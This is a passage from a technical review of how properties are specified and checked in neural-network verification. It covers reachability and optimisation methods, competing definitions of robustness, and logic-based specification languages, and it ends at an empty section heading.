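*Reachability* methods push the set X through the network, layer by layer, and check whether all the outputs lie in Y. In the two-neuron network from the first section, with radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.2), the first hidden neuron receives values between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second between −0.8 and −0.4. After the ReLU, y1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and y2 is zero, so the network assigns class 1 to every input in X. If a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, an exact method has to cut the set in two,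 and a layer of k neurons can produce 2^k pieces. Approximate methods enclose all the pieces in one larger shape. The final check is simple when Y is a polytope, because the method can test one inequality at a time, but harder when Y is a union, because a set can lie inside a union without lying inside any single part of it.

*Optimisation* methods search for a violation by passing the constraints x ∈ X, y = f(x) and y ∉ Y to a solver. Each ReLU gets a binary variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, which lets linear constraints represent the network. The condition y ∉ Y must also be a list of linear inequalities that all hold, so Y must be the complement of a polytope. A faster variant, dual optimisation, only calculates an upper limit on how far one linear expression of the outputs can exceed its bound, so Y must be a single half-space.

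*Search* methods divide the problem into cases, and every one in the survey is combined with one of the other two approaches. ReluVal, for example, repeatedly halves the input box and bounds the outputs for each half. Reluplex fixes ReLUs as on or off one at a time and solves the linear problem that remains.

The table shows what this means for a classifier with ten classes, according to the survey's list of accepted sets.

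| Methods | Accepted output set Y | "Class 1 always wins" | "Class 1 never wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExactReach, AI2, MaxSens, Neurify | polytope | one query | no direct form |
| NSVerify, MIPVerify, ILP, Planet, Reluplex | complement of a polytope | nine queries, one per rival class | one query |
| Duality, ConvDual, Certify, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip | half-space | nine queries | no direct form |
| Sherlock, BaB, DLV | an interval for a single output | needs extra layers | needs extra layers |

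The extra layers come from a footnote in the survey, and they help with the other rows too. For three classes, one adds an output

y′ = max(y2 − y1, y3 − y1).

Class 1 has the highest score, possibly tied, exactly when y′ ≤ 0, and some other class scores higher exactly when y′ > 0, so both properties can be written as constraints on y′. ReLU neurons can compute the maximum exactly, as in Bollig's example in the first section. A restriction on the output set therefore seldom prevents a property from being expressed, but the added neurons make the network larger.

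In their experiment on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues got around the restriction more simply. The three reachability methods had to prove that the correct digit d scored highest, while the other methods only had to prove that d scored higher than d + 1 (or higher than 0 when d was 9). A network that reads a 3 as an 8 can pass the second test, so a result of "holds" from these other methods doesn't establish local robustness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the properties differ and mostly report the two sets of results separately.

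The choice of form also determines whether a property allows ties. In the survey, a polytope includes its boundary, so its complement excludes it. "Class 1 scores higher than class 2" therefore allows a tie when written as the polytope y2 − y1 ≤ 0, but not when written as the complement of y1 − y2 ≤ 0. Liu and colleagues define robustness with a strict inequality but describe the set as a polytope, so a reader who codes the definition as a polytope may end up with a slightly weaker property that allows ties.

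The survey's code for ExactReach, AI2 and MaxSens also requires the output polytope to be bounded. The region where class 1 has the highest score is unbounded, since scores can be arbitrarily large. Users have to bound it with a box, and if that box is too small to contain every output, a true property will appear to fail.

Input sets are simpler, but the survey describes them inconsistently. Its table lists polytope inputs for only four of the 18 methods, and one of these is MaxSens, whose own chapter requires a box. The table lists box inputs for NSVerify, but its code accepts polytopes. The difference between boxes and polytopes matters for hyperproperties because a box cannot express their closeness condition.

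### What a verifier returns

The methods also differ in what they report. The simplest result is that the property holds, is violated, or could not be decided. Some methods add a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. Others solve the minimisation problem from the previous section and return the largest safe radius, the distance from x0 to the nearest input that violates the property. This is useful for measuring robustness without choosing a radius first. For the two-neuron network at (0.8, 0.2), the radius is 0.3 if a tie counts as a violation. Reachability methods return the set of possible outputs, so one calculation can settle several properties with the same X. With radius 0.1, for instance, the output set shows that class 1 wins and that its score never exceeds 0.8.

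Under the survey's definitions, only a complete method has to be right when it returns "violated". An approximate method may return "violated" merely because its enlarged output set extends outside Y. This happened in a test on an ACAS Xu network, where the property was that a distant intruder should lead to the advice "clear of conflict". Earlier work had proved the property, and Reluplex confirmed a version of it in 2,911 seconds, but MaxSens returned "violated" after 0.4 seconds. Under the convention of sat and unsat, the right answer would have been "unknown". It is safest to treat "violated" as a refutation only when it comes with a counterexample that can be run through the network.

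The other is the safe radius. Liu and colleagues state that the property is violated whenever the safe radius is smaller than the distance from x0 to the farthest point of X. That is correct if X contains every input within that distance, but not for other shapes. Suppose x2 is fixed at 0.2 in the two-neuron network and x1 ranges from 0.4 to 1.2. The farthest point is 0.4 away from (0.8, 0.2), which exceeds the safe radius of 0.3, but x1 is always larger than x2, so the network always chooses class 1. The nearest counterexample lies outside X. The survey's code for MIPVerify avoids this mistake by searching only inside X. It therefore reports a radius only when it finds a violation, so a user who wants the safe radius has to start with a large enough X.

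### The accompanying code

The survey comes with a package for the Julia programming language, which *NeuralVerification.jl* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) presents with a worked example. A user creates a "problem" from a network, an input set and an output set, chooses a method and calls `solve`. The sets are ordinary Julia objects, so the user can easily replace a box with a polytope and see which methods still accept the problem. This makes the package a good way to learn how the form of a property affects verification.

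It is less suitable for real verification work, since Liu and colleagues chose readable code over fast code. On a toy network with four hidden neurons, all 16 methods tested proved the property, but ExactReach took 56 seconds and AI2 took 251. On the digit networks, with 150 problems and a limit of 2,500 seconds each, ExactReach, Planet and Reluplex finished none. These timings don't show how current verifiers perform, which the competition benchmarks measure. Some implementations also differ from the originals. DLV, for example, is complete in its original version but not in this one. The survey's text dates from October 2020, so it is worth checking when the package's repository last changed before building on it. A later Julia toolbox, *ModelVerification.jl* (2024), is another option to consider.

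### Three other surveys

In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) sort the literature by three kinds of property. *Invariance* is the familiar form with a precondition and a postcondition. *Equivalence*, which Cordeiro and colleagues also list, compares two networks. *Invertibility* goes from outputs back to inputs. Almost all the work they found was on invariance, with two papers on invertibility and one on equivalence.

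Equivalence fits the set form if one feeds the same input to both networks and takes the difference of their outputs as the new output. Y is then a small box around zero. However, the survey's formula compares the networks only on inputs where both outputs meet the postcondition, so it misses cases where a compressed network's output is so wrong that it violates the postcondition. Removing the postcondition from the formula fixes this.

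The formula for invertibility has a bigger problem:

∀y. ∃x. (post(y) ∧ y = f(x)) ⇒ pre(x).

Read literally, it is true of any network that has at least two different outputs. For every y one can pick an x that the network maps to something else, which makes the left side false and the implication true. A more useful statement is that some permitted input produces each output of interest:

∀y. post(y) ⇒ ∃x. (pre(x) ∧ y = f(x)).

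This reverses the usual check, since Y must now lie inside the set of reachable outputs. A method that overestimates the reachable set cannot prove that it does. Leofante and colleagues suggest that it may be more interesting to find an input that produces one particular output, which is an ordinary query. If the query is unsatisfiable, no permitted input can produce that output, and they note that knowing this could help with debugging.

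In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) consider whole autonomous systems, such as cars and drones. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever formalise every specification of such a system, and they see monitoring during operation as one of the most plausible safeguards. They also address where properties come from, which the set form leaves open, by describing programs that infer specifications from a system's behaviour as formulas in signal temporal logic.

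In one of these methods, by Jin and colleagues, an engineer supplies a formula with blanks, such as "the engine speed always stays below v". One program looks for the tightest value of v that fits the behaviour seen so far, and a second searches for a run that breaks the formula. They tested the method on models of an automatic transmission, a fuel controller and a diesel engine. Another method learns only from examples of good behaviour. It needs a measure of tightness, because a very high limit on v would fit every example and exclude nothing. Mined formulas are useful as drafts, but they describe what a system does, which may not be what it should do. If the transmission model over-revs the engine, the mined limit will permit over-revving, so an engineer has to notice that the limit is too high.

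Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, have the widest scope. Besides neural networks, they cover support vector machines, ensembles of decision trees, and methods for checking data preparation and training, though they note that few methods address those earlier stages. Their example property for neural networks requires a single output to be positive for every input in a box, so the query is whether any input in the box gives an output of zero or less. They also relate the field to Kurd and Kelly's earlier list of safety goals and find that most methods serve only two of them: outputs should withstand disturbances to the inputs, and outputs should not be hazardous.

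Their account of aviation software helps explain why specification is such a problem for neural networks. One success they describe is Astrée, a program that checks aircraft control code for run-time errors such as invalid memory access. It can check programs of a few million lines without a separate specification for each one, because the C language standard already defines what counts as an error. No such standard defines a wrong output for a neural network.

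### What does not fit into sets

All four surveys concentrate on methods for checking properties, and even with the work on mining formulas, the engineer still has to decide whether a formula is right. The set form is also too narrow for many requirements. It describes a single run, so anyone with a fairness or monotonicity requirement has to build the two-copy network first. It also cannot express a postcondition that mentions the input, such as "the controller's output never exceeds its first input". The usual remedy is to extend the network to return that input as an extra output.

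Probabilities are a more serious obstacle, because a single bad input makes a set property false. The two-neuron network at radius 0.31, where about one input in 1,900 breaks robustness, gets the same result as a network that fails on half the square. Only the first network would meet a requirement such as "at most 0.1% of inputs change class", but no choice of X and Y expresses that requirement for the network as it stands. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies branch and bound, which Liu and colleagues cover as a search method, to such requirements, so the search techniques carry over better than the form of the property does.

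Behavior over time is also difficult to verify. Liu and colleagues exclude recurrent networks and closed-loop systems, in which the network's output affects its next input. One can check a closed-loop system over a fixed number of steps by chaining together a copy of the network for each step, along with a model of the physical system. Urban and Miné describe how Scheibler and colleagues tried this for a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, but could handle only a few steps and very basic safety properties. Even a successful proof does not cover what happens after the last step.

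*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still cites the 2020 survey, along with a more specialised survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues on vision-based autonomous systems. For newer kinds of property, papers on individual tools are a better guide. For instance, *NNV3* (2026) is about a successor to one of the reachability tools that Liu and colleagues list, and cites extensions of that tool to fairness and to networks that operate on graphs.

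## Surveys of robustness and trustworthiness: competing definitions of one property

Researchers have defined local robustness with several different formulas. A network can satisfy one of them and violate another at the same input, so the claim that a network is robust means little without the formula.

### Robustness, reachability, intervals and Lipschitz bounds

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) cover 202 papers in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. In their view, users can trust a system if an authority has certified it and someone can explain its behaviour. For certification, they define four properties, each over a region η of inputs, such as all images within some distance of a given image.

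*Local robustness* requires all inputs in η to get the same class. A targeted version only forbids one particular class, so that, for example, no image close to this red light may be read as green. *Output reachability* concerns the exact set of outputs,

Reach(f, η) = {f(x) : x ∈ η},

and requires it to equal a given set Y. The *interval property* only requires Y to be convex and to contain every output. The *Lipschitz property* limits how fast the outputs change:

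|f(x1) − f(x2)| ≤ L · ‖x1 − x2‖ for all x1, x2 in η.

The printed formula for local robustness has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It begins "for every x in η there is a class l" and then requires l to have the highest score, which is true of every network because every input has some top class. The accompanying text shows that the order should be "there is a class l such that for every x in η". Output reachability is stricter than most users want, because it requires the network to produce every output in Y. If a steering angle must stay between −30 and 30 degrees, a network that never steers beyond 20 fails output reachability. The interval property is the right choice for this requirement, and it is the set form of the previous section with a convex Y.

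Reachable sets and Lipschitz constants can both be used to prove robustness. Let Y_l be the set of outputs in which class l has the highest score. The network is robust on η exactly when Reach(f, η) lies inside some Y_l. As with the approximate methods of the previous section, a larger set that contains all the outputs also proves robustness if it fits inside Y_l. Because Y_l is convex, the smallest convex set containing the outputs fits inside it exactly when the outputs do. A Lipschitz constant L also gives a set that contains all the outputs, since no output can move further than L times the radius of η.

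The two-neuron network from the first section shows how this leads to a safe radius. At (0.8, 0.2) its outputs are 0.6 and 0. Neither output moves by more than 2d when each input changes by at most d, so L = 2. Within radius d, y1 is therefore at least 0.6 − 2d and y2 at most 2d. Class 1 wins whenever

0.6 − 2d > 2d,

that is, for every d below 0.15. The true limit is 0.3. The calculation loses half of it by assuming that y1 can fall and y2 can rise by the full amount at once, whereas y2 actually stays at zero until x2 exceeds x1. Applying the bound to the difference y1 − y2, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 2, gives 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, the exact answer.

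The estimate of the constant must not be too low. An estimate of 1 would give a safe radius of 0.6, although the network has a counterexample at distance 0.35. Huang and colleagues list a method that estimates the constant using extreme value theory. They class its guarantee as statistical, so the method does not prove that the resulting radius is safe.

### A complaint repeated after seven years

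Huang and colleagues object that researchers express these properties in different ways and have developed ad hoc techniques for each. They call for a single high-level language, comparable to the temporal logics used for concurrent systems, so that general techniques could check any property written in it. Yet two of their own four properties, robustness around a fixed input and the interval property, already share the form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, as does half of output reachability. Only the Lipschitz property compares two runs. Since learned networks come without specifications, they also suggest deriving some from how the training data are distributed in the input space, but they don't develop this into a method.

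*Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) covers a narrower field, reviewing 12 works that apply model checking to neural networks. Model checking represents a system as a set of states and explores all of them. The review similarly criticises the works' specifications as informal, unstandardised and limited in what they can express. The three works on binarised networks, which use only the values +1 and −1, each use a different specification formalism.

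This review is most useful to readers looking for properties because it collects temporal-logic formulas. One formula specifies local robustness for binarised networks. It measures distance as the number of positions in which two inputs differ, which suits inputs whose values can only be +1 or −1. Another defines "robustness" using statements such as "the number of iterative attacks is fewer than 1,000" and "the prediction error is greater than the average one". These statements describe how a test proceeds, so the formula does not establish anything about a region of inputs.

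The review's three categories, robustness, safety and consistency, also overlap despite their different names. The review first describes safety as the absence of unexpected behaviour that could endanger people, but then formalises it as robustness at a point. A network "verified as safe" in this sense may therefore have no guarantee of the kind given by the ACAS Xu rules. Consistency means that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, which is also close to robustness.

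### What 39 verification papers check

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, divide verification into three steps. *Formalisation* writes the property, *reduction* turns the network and the property into a standard problem, such as a list of constraints, and *reasoning* solves that problem. Their formalisation is

(‖xa − xb‖ ≤ Δ) → (ya = yb),

where xa is the original input, xb the perturbed one, and ya and yb are the network's answers. This describes a single pair of inputs. To get local robustness, the reader has to add "for every xb". Adding "for every xa" as well gives global robustness, which fails for almost every classifier when taken literally.

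Meng and colleagues sort 39 works by these steps. Their survey distinguishes six kinds of reduction and five kinds of reasoning, but its table has only two kinds of property. The table lists 29 works under a norm, a standard measure of the size of a perturbation. Of these, 27 use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate, and only five handle Euclidean distance. The properties are this uniform partly because the survey included only works whose main contribution was robustness verification.

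The survey labels the other ten works "fixed input pattern", but this label is a poor guide to what a tool can check. Elsewhere in the survey, a fixed pattern is something an attacker adds to part of an image, yet these ten include Reluplex and Marabou, which accept general linear constraints. The *Reluplex* paper (2017) also reports tests of local robustness.

The sorting is useful for choosing a tool once the property is settled, but much less so for choosing the property. The table shows which activation functions and software frameworks each tool supports. Only 13 of the 39 tools were built on TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks. Meng and colleagues mention tolerant versions of the property, for networks that output a quantity or a short list of likely classes, but give no formula for them.

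### The correct class or the network's own answer

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define local robustness as requiring every nearby input to get the correct label. Meng and colleagues instead require every nearby input to get the label the network gives the original input. The two definitions can give different results when the network misclassifies the original input. If the correct class at (0.8, 0.2) were class 2, the two-neuron network would violate the first definition at every radius, including zero, but satisfy the second at every radius below 0.3.

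Kwiatkowska and Zhang use both versions. Their *maximal safe radius*, the safe radius of the previous section, is defined relative to the network's own prediction. The share of test images that are robust in this sense can exceed the network's accuracy, which is impossible under the correct-label version, so anyone who reports that share should report accuracy too.

The maximal safe radius can be hard to compute exactly. For one traffic sign, a method that computes lower and upper bounds proved that no change up to a Euclidean distance of 1.463 alters the class, and its best upper bound was about 3. The true radius is somewhere in between, so the class is guaranteed to stay the same only up to 1.463.

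They also describe a property that tolerates some failures. A network satisfies (X, Y, p) if at least a fraction p of the volume of X leads to outputs in Y. This can express the requirement from the previous section that at most 0.1% of inputs change class. At radius 0.31, the two-neuron network breaks robustness on about one part in 1,900 of the square, so it meets the requirement with p = 0.999. In their own example, a method proves that the postcondition holds on at least 94.3% of a square, which is enough for p = 0.9. They prove earlier in the paper that it holds on the whole square. Volume gives every input in X equal weight, but real disturbances may make some inputs more likely than others.

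### Four definitions and which of them imply which

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) give the most careful comparison of definitions in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. They identify which property each common method of training for robustness actually optimizes for, and find four different properties.

| Definition | Requirement for every input within ε of a data point | Training method |
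|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the correct class has the highest score | adding perturbed copies to the training data |
| Strong classification robustness | the score of the correct class exceeds η | penalising violations of a logical formula |
| Standard robustness | the output moves by at most δ | training on worst-case perturbations |
| Lipschitz robustness | the output moves by at most L times the distance | limiting the network's Lipschitz constant |

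Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, because two classes cannot both have more than half the probability.

Casadio and colleagues also claim that some networks satisfy standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L. That is possible for functions in general, but not for ReLU networks, which consist of finitely many linear pieces. For a ReLU network, some L is always large enough, though it may be larger than the one in the specification.

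Neither classification definition implies, or is implied by, either of the other two definitions. Suppose a network gives an image a 51% chance of being a 7, and a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, so the answer becomes 9. The output barely changes, so standard robustness holds, but classification robustness fails. If the small change instead raises the probability from 51% to 91%, the class stays the same, so classification robustness holds, but standard robustness fails.

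The same is true of the two-neuron network. At (0.8, 0.2) with radius 0.31, no output moves by more than 0.62, so standard robustness holds with δ = 0.7 even though the class can change. With radius 0.2, the class cannot change, but y1 can move by 0.4, so standard robustness fails with δ = 0.3.

The two definitions can be connected at a particular input. If no score moves by more than δ, and the top class leads by more than 2δ at the original input, no other class can overtake it. Measuring the lead takes one run of the network, so anyone who verifies standard robustness for a classifier can choose δ to be less than half the lead.

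### Training for one definition and checking another

Casadio and colleagues tested how much training a network for one definition helps it satisfy another. They used small greyscale images of clothing and of German traffic signs, with ten classes each. For each dataset they trained a baseline network and three more, each with an added penalty for violating one of the definitions. Every network had one hidden layer of 30 neurons. They used Marabou to check the networks on 200 test images with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. The table gives the percentage of images for which the other two properties held, with clothing first and traffic signs second.

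| Property checked | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

They advise training for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger property, in order to verify standard robustness, the weaker one. The loss of accuracy seems small. In similar networks with 100 hidden neurons, Lipschitz training lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.6% on clothing images and raised it slightly on traffic signs.

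However, the comparison isn't entirely fair. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allowed the output to move by at most 1, while the standard definition allowed 10. The Lipschitz networks therefore trained against a limit at least ten times as strict. Their advantage may come from that stricter limit rather than from the form of the property. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have helped separate the two explanations.

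Another problem is that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness only when the outputs are probabilities, but these networks output scores between −100 and 100 because Marabou could not handle softmax. A score of 0.6 for the correct class meets the threshold of η = 0.52 even if another class scores 5. This may partly explain why training for strong classification robustness improved ordinary classification robustness so little.

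The traffic-sign results also show how much the choice of δ matters. The Lipschitz-trained network had standard robustness on 97% of the images but classification robustness on only 4.5%. With δ = 10, standard robustness guarantees that the top class stays the same only if its lead is more than 20. The 97% figure is correct, but it is very weak evidence that the network would keep classifying the signs correctly.

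Random testing made the networks look even more robust. When Casadio and colleagues sampled perturbed inputs at random, 100% satisfied standard robustness and over 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. They called these results deceptive and left them out of the detailed comparison.

### Choosing a distance, a radius and an output condition

A robustness property needs a distance measure, and the choice of measure affects which changes the property covers. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under both measures. Of these two changes, a property with ℓ∞ radius 0.1 therefore covers only the brightening, and one with Euclidean radius 1 covers only the single-pixel change.

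Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red light as green. A proof for small ℓ∞ changes would not rule this out. Meng and colleagues say the ℓ∞ norm is popular because it matches an early and widely used attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount. The norm also produces a box, the easiest shape for most verifiers to handle. Huang and colleagues would prefer measures closer to human perception, such as structural similarity, but note that these are harder to compute.

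Meng and colleagues warn that a tiny radius ε doesn't reflect how robust the network really is, and that a large one includes inputs that should get a different answer. The data can provide an upper limit. If two images with different labels are 0.15 apart and ε is 0.1, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so classification robustness requires the network to assign it two classes at once, which is impossible. A useful first check is therefore that no two differently labelled data points are closer than 2ε. A sensible lower limit is the size of the disturbances expected in use, such as sensor noise.

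The last choice is whether the class or the score must stay stable. Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions, because the class should be allowed to change near a genuine boundary between classes, such as when a digit could be a 7 or a 9. They admit that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret and Lipschitz robustness the hardest, since few people could say how much the probabilities should change for a given distance between images.

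Their advice suits networks whose scores matter in themselves, such as one that outputs a steering angle. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe an individual fairness property of the same kind, which limits how far the outputs for two similar people may differ. But if a car brakes whenever the top class is "stop sign", the class is what matters, and the 97% and 4.5% figures above show that a limit on scores can be a poor substitute for one on the class.

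### Small perturbations and real harm

A network can be robust to small perturbations and still be dangerous. Huang and colleagues describe a driving network that steered left instead of right after researchers added rain to the image. Rain can change many pixels by a large amount, so a proof of robustness to small changes would not cover it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang report a similar problem with text, where models trained to withstand word substitutions still failed when researchers altered a sentence's syntax or meaning. Those researchers argued for a definition of robustness that covers negation and sarcasm. Ordinary robustness also treats all mistakes alike, although reading a red light as green is far worse than reading it as amber. Targeted robustness can single out the dangerous mistake, but someone has to identify that mistake first.

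The main argument for robustness is that it is easy to specify. A dataset supplies the points and labels, and a script can write a query for each point without help from an expert in the network's task. Casadio and colleagues could run about 4,800 checks, covering three properties on eight networks, without knowing anything about traffic signs or clothing beyond the labels. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the result is a formal specification. Some judgement is still necessary, because choosing the distance and radius means deciding which changes ought to be harmless.

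Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as a nearby input that a person would classify in the same way as the original but the network does not. When the radius is small enough that people see no difference, any counterexample near a correctly classified image is a real error. A proof at that radius rules out only errors caused by changes too small to see. Robustness checks at a small radius are therefore better at finding faults in a perception network than at showing that it is safe. An engineer who expects a particular disturbance, such as rain or a tilted camera, needs a property that describes it.

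## Textbooks and lecture notes: properties as logic

Someone who needs a property that no catalogue lists has to build it from simpler conditions, using logic to combine them. Albarghouthi's 2021 textbook and the lecture notes Bollig published in April 2026 explain how to do this. Each defines a small specification language and shows how to turn a specification into a formula that a solver can check.

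### Preconditions, calls and postconditions

A specification in Albarghouthi's language has three parts:

{ precondition }  r ← f(x)  { postcondition }

The middle part runs the network f on the input x and stores the result in r. The notation resembles that of Hoare logic, a 1969 system for proving ordinary programs correct, but the book leaves out the proof rules.

One example with a single call concerns the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks:

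{ d ≥ 55947, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 }  r ← f(d, v_own, v_int, …)  { score of "do nothing" in r is below 1500 }

Here d is the distance to the intruder in feet, and v_own and v_int are the speeds of the two aircraft. If the intruder is far away and much slower, doing nothing must get a low score. These networks select the action with the lowest score, but the postcondition doesn't require that action to be doing nothing. A network that gives 1,400 to doing nothing and 1,000 to a sharp left turn satisfies the specification but still turns.

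Monotonicity compares two calls:

{ x > x′ }  r ← f(x), r′ ← f(x′)  { r ≥ r′ }

The book misprints the postcondition as r′ ≥ r′, which is true of every network, but the sentence below it gives the intended meaning.

The calls can also go to two different networks, for instance to check whether a small network g can replace a large network f. Requiring the same class on every possible input is too strict, because most combinations of pixels are noise. The book therefore only compares the networks near a finite set S of images:

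{ x1 ∈ S, |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.1, |x1 − x3| ≤ 0.1 }  r1 ← f(x2), r2 ← g(x3)  { class(r1) = class(r2) }

This requires more than equivalence, because the two networks may receive different images. Even if g is an exact copy of f, the specification fails unless f is robust around every image in S. A test of equivalence alone should use x2 in both calls.

### From a specification to a formula

The book translates specifications into linear real arithmetic, whose formulas are linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". A ReLU neuron with input a and output y becomes

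(a > 0 ⇒ y = a) ∧ (a ≤ 0 ⇒ y = 0).

The formulas for all the neurons, together with equations that connect each neuron to the next, form one formula F for the whole network. Its length grows in proportion to the size of the network. With precondition P and postcondition Q, the specification becomes

(P ∧ F) ⇒ Q,

with one copy of F for each call. The query is therefore P ∧ F ∧ ¬Q.

For the two-neuron network at (0.8, 0.2) with radius 0.1, P is 0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.9 ∧ 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.3, and Q is y1 > y2. The solver searches for values that satisfy P, F and y1 ≤ y2, and it can split the search by whether the first neuron's input, x1 − x2, is positive. If the input is zero or negative, then x1 ≤ x2, which contradicts P. If it is positive, then y1 is at least 0.4 and y2 is zero, which contradicts y1 ≤ y2. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds.

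### Where the algorithms accept less

The chapter on specifications deliberately puts no limits on P and Q, but the algorithms in later chapters need both in linear real arithmetic. This excludes one of the book's own examples, in which a network predicts the next state of a pendulum and the energy E must not increase:

{ true }  v′, h′, w′ ← f(v, h, w)  { E(h′, w′) ≤ E(h, w) }

The energy is mgh + 0.5ml²w², which is not linear because it contains the square of the angular velocity w. The best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The formula also uses h for the height, but the text defines h as the horizontal position and v as the vertical one, so mgh should be mgv.

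Monotonicity poses a smaller problem. Its query, x > x′ ∧ r < r′, uses strict inequalities, but the book's version of the simplex algorithm, which solves the linear inequalities, accepts only ≤ and ≥. Replacing > with ≥ and < with ≤ would make the query satisfiable for every network, because x = x′ gives r = r′. The book refers readers to a paper for a version that handles strict inequalities.

Linear arithmetic can only approximate networks that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. The book encloses the curve in rectangles, so an input between 0 and 1, for example, can give any output between 0.5 and 0.73. As with other approximate methods, only an unsat answer is conclusive.

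The last part of the book presents faster approximate methods and applies them almost entirely to robustness. The simplest one works with boxes, so it can't represent the condition x > x′ in monotonicity. To prove that replacing words with synonyms never changes a film review's classification, it gives each word an interval spanning the numbers that represent its synonyms, but that interval can also include other words. If "delightful" is 0.2, its synonym "enjoyable" is 0.6 and "dreadful" happens to be 0.4, the interval includes "dreadful", and the proof will probably fail. Albarghouthi acknowledges that each new kind of property may need custom operations for each approximate method.

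### A logic with quantifiers

Bollig's language, neural network logic (NNL), consists of linear real arithmetic with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", plus statements of the form N(x) = y, meaning that the network N maps x to y. Fairness, for example, becomes

∀x, x′, y, y′: N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ x ∈ R ∧ x′ ∈ R ∧ (xi = x′i for every i in K) ⇒ argmax(y) = argmax(y′).

K lists the attributes that are not sensitive, R is the set of inputs under consideration, and argmax(y) is the set of top-scoring classes. Unlike the refined definition by Athavale and colleagues, this formula also covers two applicants who differ in only one of several sensitive attributes.

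NNL can also mix the two quantifiers. The following formula requires the network to be able to produce every possible output:

∀y1, y2 ∃x1, x2: N(x1, x2) = (y1, y2).

The two-neuron network fails this requirement because its outputs are never negative. The requirement has the pattern "for all, there exists", which Albarghouthi's language cannot express because all its variables are implicitly quantified with "for all". The corrected version of invertibility in the section on verification algorithms has the same pattern.

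NNL can also describe a closed-loop system over a fixed number of steps, as long as the physical system is linear. For example, N(x) = u ∧ x′ = 0.9x + u ∧ N(x′) = u′ describes two steps with a controller N.

Some NNL formulas are impractically long. In one of the notes' examples, a network predicts votes from the ages of a group of people, and the order of the ages should not matter. The notes' formula lists every ordering, which is 3,628,800 orderings for ten people. Nine conditions would be enough, each requiring that swapping one pair of neighbouring inputs never changes the output, because repeated swaps can produce any ordering.

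### What an algorithm can decide, and how fast

Bollig proves that NNL is *decidable* for ReLU networks, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any statement is true. The algorithm first replaces each network with a formula in linear real arithmetic, much as in the textbook. It then writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that accepts exactly the strings that solve the formula. One automaton checks addition digit by digit, carrying as in school arithmetic. Others handle "or", "not" and "there exists". The statement is true if the final automaton accepts any string. However, the upper bound Bollig cites for the size of the automata is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

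Most practical queries are only about whether an input with certain properties exists, so they need no "for all". Bollig shows that this existential part of NNL is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. It is in NP because a solution is easy to check. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which "or" branches apply, only linear inequalities remain. "Complete" means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

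The proof of hardness starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula such as this one true:

(X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ ¬X3) ∧ (¬X2 ∨ X3 ∨ X4)

The proof turns the formula into a network and a query:

1. Each variable Xi becomes an input xi, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Each bracket becomes a ReLU expression. The first is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For a negated variable, 1 − xi replaces xi.
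3. An output y adds up the brackets, so y = 3 exactly when all three are true.
4. Because inputs are real numbers, x1 could also be 0.5. To prevent this, the network gets an extra output zi = ReLU(xi − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − xi) − 0.5 for each input, which is zero only if xi is 0 or 1.

The query is whether any input gives y = 3 and every zi = 0. The answer is sat exactly when some assignment makes the original formula true. In this example, setting X2 and X3 to true and the others to false does so. A verifier that answered all such queries in polynomial time would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

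This query has no precondition and only a few linear equations on the outputs, so choosing a simpler property does not remove the difficulty. The proof follows Sälzer and Lange (2021), who found flaws in earlier proofs and showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the problem is already hard for networks with just one layer. These worst-case results do not predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network. If a network has no nonlinear activation functions, queries of this form take polynomial time.

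### Smooth activation functions and recurrent networks

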